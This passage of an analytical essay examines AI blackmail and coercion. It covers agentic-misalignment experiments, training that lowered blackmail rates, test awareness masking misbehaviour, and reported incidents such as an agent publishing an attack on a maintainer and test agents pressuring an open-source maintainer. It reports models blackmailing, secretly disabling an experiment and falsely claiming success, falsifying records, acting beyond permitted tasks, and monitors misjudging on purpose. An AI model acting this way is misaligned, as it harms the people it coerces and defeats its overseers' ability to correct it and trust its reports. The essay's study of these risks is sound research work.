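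Training a model on copies of the test is risky because it may learn to pass the test without becoming safer in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model not trained on those scenarios.

Training on conversations about other people's problems lowered the misbehaviour rate as much as training on the copied scenes did, with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, a user describes a difficult choice in which breaking a rule would serve a reasonable purpose, and Claude gives careful advice. The AI is never under threat. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers normally had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants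 Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories, unrelated to blackmail, in which AIs behave admirably. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and they expect more of this material to lower it further. The result is good evidence for their explanation, because the model behaved differently in the role of an AI after it had read different material about AIs.

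Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, never blackmailing anyone.

### Why a score of zero does not settle it

Outside researchers have found similar results. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), a sequel to the post about small models, covers 22 models from nine developers. The newest Claude and GPT models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, blackmailed the executive in 0% to 1% of runs, even with the permissive instructions. GPT-4.1, an older model, had done so in 91%.

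Other companies' models had not improved in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed the executive in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. Safety instructions lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate only to 64%, although they lowered the related V4 Flash's rate from 95% to 10%. The danger would remain even if Claude and GPT models never blackmailed anyone again, and attackers can run DeepSeek V4 Pro themselves because it is an open model.

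A score of zero is also hard to interpret when a model recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scene as a test and explained how it was designed to manipulate the model. The post interprets the model's refusals as a sign that training taught it to reason well about self-preservation, but one reader suspected that it behaved well because it knew researchers were watching.

Anthropic also doubted that its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios showed what Haiku 4.5, the first model in its run of perfect scores, would do in a real emergency. The company's published document about its tests of the model, which Willison quotes, omits full results from those scenarios because the model had often said that it was in a test.

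Researchers have since tried to separate good behaviour from test awareness. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent its awareness of being tested. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. This is better evidence than the model's own statements because the researchers changed the awareness directly, though interfering with a model's internals may affect other things too. If the result is right, awareness was hiding some willingness to blackmail. But 7% is far below the rates of older Claude models, so the training had probably helped too.

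Newer models may also have been trained on text about the test, including the affair, the shutdown and plenty of commentary on both. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining data predated Anthropic's account of the blackmail, so those models could not have recognised the scenario from it.

A test with few runs can miss rare failures. If a model's true blackmail rate were one in 1,000, a test of 100 runs would find no blackmail about 90% of the time. If 10,000 copies of that model met the same situation, about ten would attempt blackmail. More runs of the same scene would reduce this uncertainty, but would reveal little about how the model behaves in different scenes. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed the executive, but it leaked secrets in 49% of runs of a scene where it could do that instead.

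Later training can undo good behaviour too. Khursheed and colleagues taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution that included rules against causing harm and cheating on tests. They then rewarded it for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Learning the constitution first slowed the change, but by the end of training the model answered about as many of these requests as a version that had never learned it. In 92% of its harmful answers, the model reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the version without the constitution.

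After being rewarded for harmful answers, every version of the model took harmful actions more often in the scenes from Anthropic's study. Rewarding it for cheating on programming tasks also increased harmful actions, but by less. Kutasov and colleagues had found that their improvements survived further training, but this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't work against what the model had learned.

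Khursheed and colleagues also found that adding reasons to the rules made little difference, which is in tension with Anthropic's emphasis on explaining the reasons behind rules. They used only one small model and deliberately artificial rewards, so the result may not hold for the largest models. Still, companies keep training their models to succeed at difficult tasks, and a badly designed task can accidentally reward cheating.

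### Exposure as a deterrent

Monitoring may deter some models from blackmail as well as detect it. *From 8B to Frontier* compares how models behave when told that a compliance team will review their actions and when told that no human will see them. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 71% of the monitored runs, 24 percentage points less than in the unmonitored ones. DeepSeek V3.2's rate hardly changed, at 94% with monitoring and 98% without.

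GPT-4.1 may have been avoiding discovery, or it may have taken the mention of a compliance team as a hint to follow the rules. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A model that behaves only when it expects an inspection is dangerous wherever it expects none, but if it only needs a reminder, developers can include one everywhere they use it. Either way, the prospect of review was a weak deterrent, since the rate was still 71%.

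### Acting for a good cause

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour instead of repeating the blackmail scene. They used an AI auditor to play the people and computer systems around a model, searched for striking failures, and then ran each scene 20 times per model. Because they developed the scenes against particular models, the rates aren't a fair basis for ranking companies.

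They describe four main kinds of failure, none of which was blackmail. In one scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that it thought would stop another model from withdrawing its consent, so it secretly disabled the experiment and reported success. It intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In another scene, several models altered a company's records to help its founder conceal a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

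In a variation on the fraud scene that came closer to human-directed blackmail, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. This was a single run, so it can't establish how often the model would do this, but it shows that a recent commercial model helped with coercion for a political end inside an organisation.

The scene most relevant to the use of insiders placed Claude Opus 4.5 at a fictional version of Anthropic, where it found evidence that the company had overstated how safe a new model was. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. Claude then gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee, listed ways to get it out and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. It threatened nobody and repeatedly warned her about the risk to her job, so this was persuasion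 rather than coercion. But it had used a person to do something it lacked the access to do itself, which is also what an AI would want from a coerced insider.

The models in these scenes often seemed to defend something they considered right rather than their own survival. Training a model to accept its own shutdown might therefore not stop it from coercing an official it believed was corrupt. This is conjecture, because Lynch and colleagues do not report a model making such a threat on its own initiative.

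The fourth kind of failure affects the defences. The researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had obeyed its instructions, when it had refused for ethical reasons. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time when a correct answer would have been used to train such refusals away, and 17% of the time when the training consequence was reversed. An AI monitor might therefore fail to report coercion if it sympathised with the purpose. Giving the judges an explicit option to abstain greatly reduced the wrong answers but did not eliminate them.

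### The MJ Rathbun case

In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no case of a model behaving this way in real use. There is still no well-documented case of an AI threatening a real person with the release of a secret without being asked to. But in two incidents in 2026, an agent pressured someone who was obstructing it.

The first case, from February 2026, appears in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, attacked the software developer Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts.

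The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent was an experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator claimed not to have told it to attack Shambaugh or to have read the post before it appeared. However, the agent's personality instructions encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

This account is hard to verify, and an operator who had ordered the attack or written part of it would have good reason to blame the agent. Even if it is true, the agent wasn't acting entirely on its own, since somebody had told it to be combative and left it unsupervised. The case is fairly similar to the experiments with permissive instructions, and is weaker evidence about what an agent would do with neutral ones.

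Lynch and colleagues say that the agent published the attack to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. That is a possible motive, but the agent made no threat beforehand and revealed no secret, so the attack was closer to retaliation than to blackmail. Shambaugh did not give in, but the attack could still have worked as pressure if he had thought that accepting the code would end the attacks, or if other maintainers had become afraid to reject an agent's work.

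### The UK government's test

The second incident happened during tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran from 25 to 28 July 2026. The tests measured how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks with some safety filters switched off. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

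In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer noticed the malicious code and refused. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, none of the agents' attempts succeeded and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not expected behaviour this severe.

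AISI describes deception and social pressure but no threat to make the maintainer worse off, so the incident was probably not coercion in the strict sense. In one respect it is more worrying than Anthropic's experiment, because the agent pressured the maintainer for being in the way of a task, when nobody had designed the scenario to produce that behavior and no shutdown was approaching. But the agents had been told to attack computer systems, which is a much more hostile task than handling office email.

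Other agents broke rules in 2026 without pressuring anyone in particular. Khursheed and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents carried on even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the permitted task. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as play-acting, because the agents acted against real targets. They are much weaker evidence about blackmail, because both maintainers could refuse without fearing that a secret would come out, unlike someone with a concealed affair or conviction.

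## Whether the threshold comes before superintelligence

To blackmail people, an AI must be able as well as willing to do it. AI blackmail becomes dangerous at different levels of ability, because sending threats to strangers takes far less skill than controlling a government. Whether the threshold comes before superintelligence therefore depends on which of four thresholds we mean.

| Threshold | Abilities it takes | Whether people have managed it |
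|---|---|---|
| 1. Threatening individuals at scale | Getting data on many people, finding secrets in it, sending threats and collecting payments | Yes. One man threatened more than 20,000 Vastaamo patients, and spammers have sent empty threats to far more people |
| 2. Controlling a few insiders | Judging whom a threat would move and how far, checking that they obeyed, and keeping them from reporting it | Yes. Secret services have coerced agents, although they usually preferred willing ones |
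| 3. Running a covert campaign against thousands for months | All of the above, plus keeping thousands of unwilling people quiet and adapting when they stall, lie or panic | No criminal is known to have done it. The Stasi came closest, but it blackmailed few of its informers and had no police to fear |
| 4. Causing a catastrophe by coercion alone | Turning obedience into mass death, with no weapons or troops except those that coerced people provide | No |

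A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. This definition, from Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), sets a lower bar than Bales's, which requires the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

An attacker doesn't have to cross the thresholds in order. An AI office assistant that reads one company's mail might control two of the company's managers without being able to reach anyone else. An AI will probably also reach each threshold earlier when a person directs it and can make up for its weaknesses.

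### How long a task AI can do

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do on their own. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has paid professionals to do most of them. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long professionals take to do tasks that METR expects the agent to complete half the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

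By November METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The first threshold doesn't require a long time horizon. Even when a campaign lasts months, much of it isn't one long task, so a horizon of sixteen hours isn't necessarily too short. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. It treats searching ten million words for a few hidden facts the same way. Mass blackmail for money is mostly work of this kind, since reading one person's mail and writing to them doesn't depend on what happens with the next person.

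A covert campaign is much more like a single long task. If one accountant confesses, the attacker may have to change what it asks of everyone who works with her, and it has to remember what it has already told each of them.

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which is six doublings from a 16-hour horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons in METR's original plot doubled every four months. If that rate continued, an agent with a 16-hour horizon in May 2026 would be followed by one with a 1,000-hour horizon in about May 2028.

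ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the 2028 date by about five months.

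Past growth may still be a poor guide to future growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

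A bigger problem is that METR's tasks involve software rather than people. METR warns that most jobs require dealing with others and have results that no program can score, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that agents can do only much shorter tasks in real research than in benchmarks. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This evidence concerns research, but blackmail is probably at least as messy because it involves handling a frightened stranger.

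The new tests in November also showed weaknesses in judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have improved their models most in coding and maths, where a program can check the answer during training. A blackmailer gets much slower and vaguer feedback. An insider who goes silent for a week may be working up the courage to obey, or may be talking to the police.

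A long campaign also has to be extremely reliable. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success, and explains that measuring them accurately at 99% would take many more tasks. Suppose that a campaign against 2,000 people takes ten messages to each, and that one message in 1,000 contains a mistake that exposes the campaign, such as one victim's details sent to another. The chance of sending all 20,000 messages without such a mistake is about two in a billion. For an even chance, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 29,000. An attacker who sent 50 messages to each of six insiders would have a 74% chance of avoiding such a mistake, even at the original rate of one in 1,000.

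### Hacking and persuasion

The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well agents attack simulated networks. These networks contain no one to threaten, so even a perfect score would only show that an agent could obtain data. The GTG-2002 extortion case is better evidence about real networks. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, many agents also coordinated with one another, as many copies of a model would have to do to run a campaign together.

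Persuasion is the closest thing to coercion that researchers have measured carefully. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

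In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21.

These results may not carry over to threats, because the AI's advantage in the policy debates seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Conversations with more factual claims also changed opinions more, even if some claims were false. A threat only has to convince the victim that the attacker has the secret. An AI may therefore be no better than a skilled human at making a single threat, though it could still make thousands at once.

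The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. An attacker that needed an insider's help for half a year couldn't rely on one persuasive conversation. The effect of threats might last longer, because the attacker can repeat them for as long as the secret matters to the victim, but nobody has measured this.

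Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who wouldn't choose to take part in such conversations might respond differently, and that £1 is a small stake. A blackmailed insider has not agreed to the conversation, may lose their career, and has good reason to hate the blackmailer.

None of these tests measures whether an AI can keep a campaign secret, or control unwilling people for months. Researchers can't ethically frighten people with their real secrets, and a volunteer who knows it is an experiment has little to fear. They could use a second AI to play the victim, but they would not know whether real people react the same way. They also can't rely on cases from outside the laboratory, because the most successful campaigns stay secret.

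### The case for an early threshold

Sotala argues that the usual focus on superintelligence is too narrow. People worry about a superintelligence because they assume it would have every ability needed to take over the world. An AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were poor at everything else. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and discusses three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

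Sotala also sets a lower bar for success. His "major strategic advantage" is enough to cause a catastrophe, whether or not the AI ends up in charge, whereas Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is enough for complete world domination.

This reasoning works well for the first two thresholds, since an AI doesn't have to be good at physics to read an accountant's mail and threaten her. It works less well for the others. An AI might cross them without being superintelligent, but the argument doesn't show how good at manipulation it would have to be. Sotala acknowledges that the dangerous level depends on circumstances, including how good the world's defences are.

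Sotala argues that human intelligence is enough to cause enormous damage, since whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. But a blackmailer would first have to control that person. The threat would fail under the compliance inequality, because hardly any secret could be worth starting a war to protect when that war might kill the target's own family.

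Sotala also explains why an AI might act before it is ready. If several AIs could each seize power given enough time, waiting would increase the risk that another moved first, so an AI might prefer a poor chance now to a worse one later. An AI that expects its developer to replace it has a similar reason to hurry. It might start a campaign that is almost certain to fail, and thousands of people could suffer before anyone stopped it.

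In his essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues instead from the number of copies of a human-level AI that could exist. Several hundred million copies would equal roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a newer version of the argument. He writes that by about 2027, the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

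With that many copies, an attacker at the first threshold would have all the labour it could use, since 10,000 copies could each blackmail a different victim. An attacker at the second threshold is seldom short of labour, and extra copies don't make an insider less likely to call the police. Thinking faster often won't help either, because, as Amodei notes, the AI may have to wait for the physical world. If the night guard's next shift is on Monday, he can't open the storeroom before then.

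At the third threshold, many copies of an AI could keep track of thousands of people, but they would also have to stay consistent with each other and send many more messages that might go wrong. At the fourth, Karnofsky's argument relies on more than coercion, because the AIs he describes also make money, develop weapons and build robots.

A simpler argument is that ordinary people already blackmail each other. The offenders who extort teenagers don't need exceptional intelligence, so an AI wouldn't either. This is good evidence that the first threshold is well below superintelligence, and the record of secret services suggests the same about the second threshold.

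But human history is evidence against crossing the third and fourth early. People have failed despite having centuries to try and, in some cases, control of whole states. AI could take over the labour of reading files and watching people, but the Stasi's preference for willing informers suggests that labour was not the only obstacle, since a larger staff would not have made coerced people more cooperative.

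### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They expect people and organisations to remain mostly in control. They also regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", so they would reject the question of whether a threshold comes before it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a more capable model becomes more powerful depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who worry about superintelligence expect greater capability to bring greater power. *AI as Normal Technology* lists many ways to control a capable system, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its job requires.

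Blackmail complicates the distinction between capability and power, because it can turn an AI's capability into power that no institution meant to grant. An assistant that is only allowed to read mail can't open the storeroom, but it may find something it can use to blackmail the guard who can. Separating capability from power therefore offers little protection at the second threshold if one insider can do something important alone. It offers more if a second person has to approve the act, or if the assistant never had access to the guard's mail.

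Narayanan and Kapoor's argument hardly applies to the first threshold, since a criminal who wants €200 from each victim doesn't need institutional power. It applies much more strongly to the third and fourth, because an attacker that wants to control a country has to get past the checks of many institutions, and being better at reading mail doesn't remove those checks.

In slides about the essay, Narayanan adds that AI greatly outperforms people only at some kinds of task. In chess, people are limited by how much they can compute, so a computer can far surpass them. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess, and gives writing as an example of a task with intrinsic limits, where more computation might not help much.

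Finding secrets in a million emails is quite like chess in this respect, but predicting what a frightened stranger will do may not be, because even the stranger may not know. The persuasion experiments give some support to both sides. AI beat some of the world's best debaters, so people had not reached the limit of what persuasion can achieve. But its advantage disappeared when it was held to human speed, which suggests that it won by writing more rather than by understanding people better.

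Another argument against an early threshold is that defenders will have AI too. Karnofsky replies to the general version of this argument that a balance between different owners of AI won't protect people if the AIs on every side coordinate against them. That would require AIs from rival companies to share an aim and manage to cooperate. When a criminal directs the attack, a bank's AI has no obvious reason to help him.

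How much defensive AI helps depends on the threshold. Bulk sextortion made money despite spam filters because a mass blackmailer needs only a few victims to pay. Someone who threatens two insiders sends so few messages that a defender's AI has little to analyze. A covert campaign against thousands is much more vulnerable to defensive AI, because under the discovery formula, even a small increase in the chance that each refusal leads to action would ruin it.

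One objection is that an AI capable of running such a campaign probably wouldn't want to, because it would have better options. To control thousands of people in secret for months, it would have to be excellent at planning, hacking and judging character. With those abilities, it could earn money, persuade people or take over machines directly, and far fewer people would have a reason to report it. The donation experiment makes this objection more plausible, since an AI persuaded strangers to give up some of their money without threatening anybody.

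The objection fails at the first threshold because a criminal may find extortion more profitable than honest work. GTG-2002 had a model that could write software for paying customers and used it to extort hospitals. At the second threshold, the AI may have no better option if the insider refuses bribes and controls something the AI can't hack. The objection is much stronger at the third and fourth thresholds, where an AI with such broad skills would seldom need blackmail.

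Even there, the objection assumes that the AI's other abilities arrive at about the same time, and they might not. An AI could be very good at reading people's mail while security measures kept it out of other computers and banks refused to give it an account. The objection also concerns what the AI would choose to do, and an AI that chooses not to coerce people is still able to. If it avoids blackmail because it has more effective ways to seize power, people are in more danger.

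### Which thresholds AI has reached

AI directed by a person appears to have crossed the first threshold. Models can find secrets for a few dollars per mailbox, identify the owners of many pseudonymous accounts and help with real extortion. Nobody has documented a case in which an AI found thousands of people's real secrets and threatened each of them, so this judgement combines abilities that researchers and criminals have demonstrated separately. Combining them is reasonable because the steps are short and an attacker can succeed despite many mistakes. Whether an AI acting on its own aims could do the same is less clear, since it would also have to get the data and receive payments without a human accomplice.

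The second threshold is disputed. Models have threatened a fictional executive in Anthropic's simulation, but this did not test whether a real person would give in or call the police. People who believe that a well-chosen insider would usually give in can argue that current AI has the necessary skills, while those who expect insiders to behave like the Vastaamo patients would say that it is far from having them. One well-documented case of a real insider obeying an AI's threat would prove that such coercion is possible, though not that it is common.

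There is no evidence that AI has crossed the third threshold. Even a 1,000-hour time horizon in 2028 would not show whether it had if METR measured that horizon on software tasks, because those tasks don't involve people who might resent the agent or report it.

There is also no evidence that AI has crossed the fourth threshold, and perhaps no AI ever will, because one that could cause ten million deaths would be very unlikely to limit itself to threats. If blackmail weakened a government and a cyberattack then shut down its hospitals, the disaster would be closer to Bales's polycrisis than to a catastrophe caused by coercion alone.

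The time between these thresholds and superintelligence could be short. After studying for 11 weeks how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control. If progress keeps accelerating, a more capable AI might overtake an attacker that needed a year to gain a hold over insiders. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will transform society over decades, attackers and defenders will both have much longer to learn.

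Bales argues that even a brief period before more radical changes might be important to get through well. Some kinds of blackmail, such as Kivimäki's mass email to the Vastaamo patients, take very little time.
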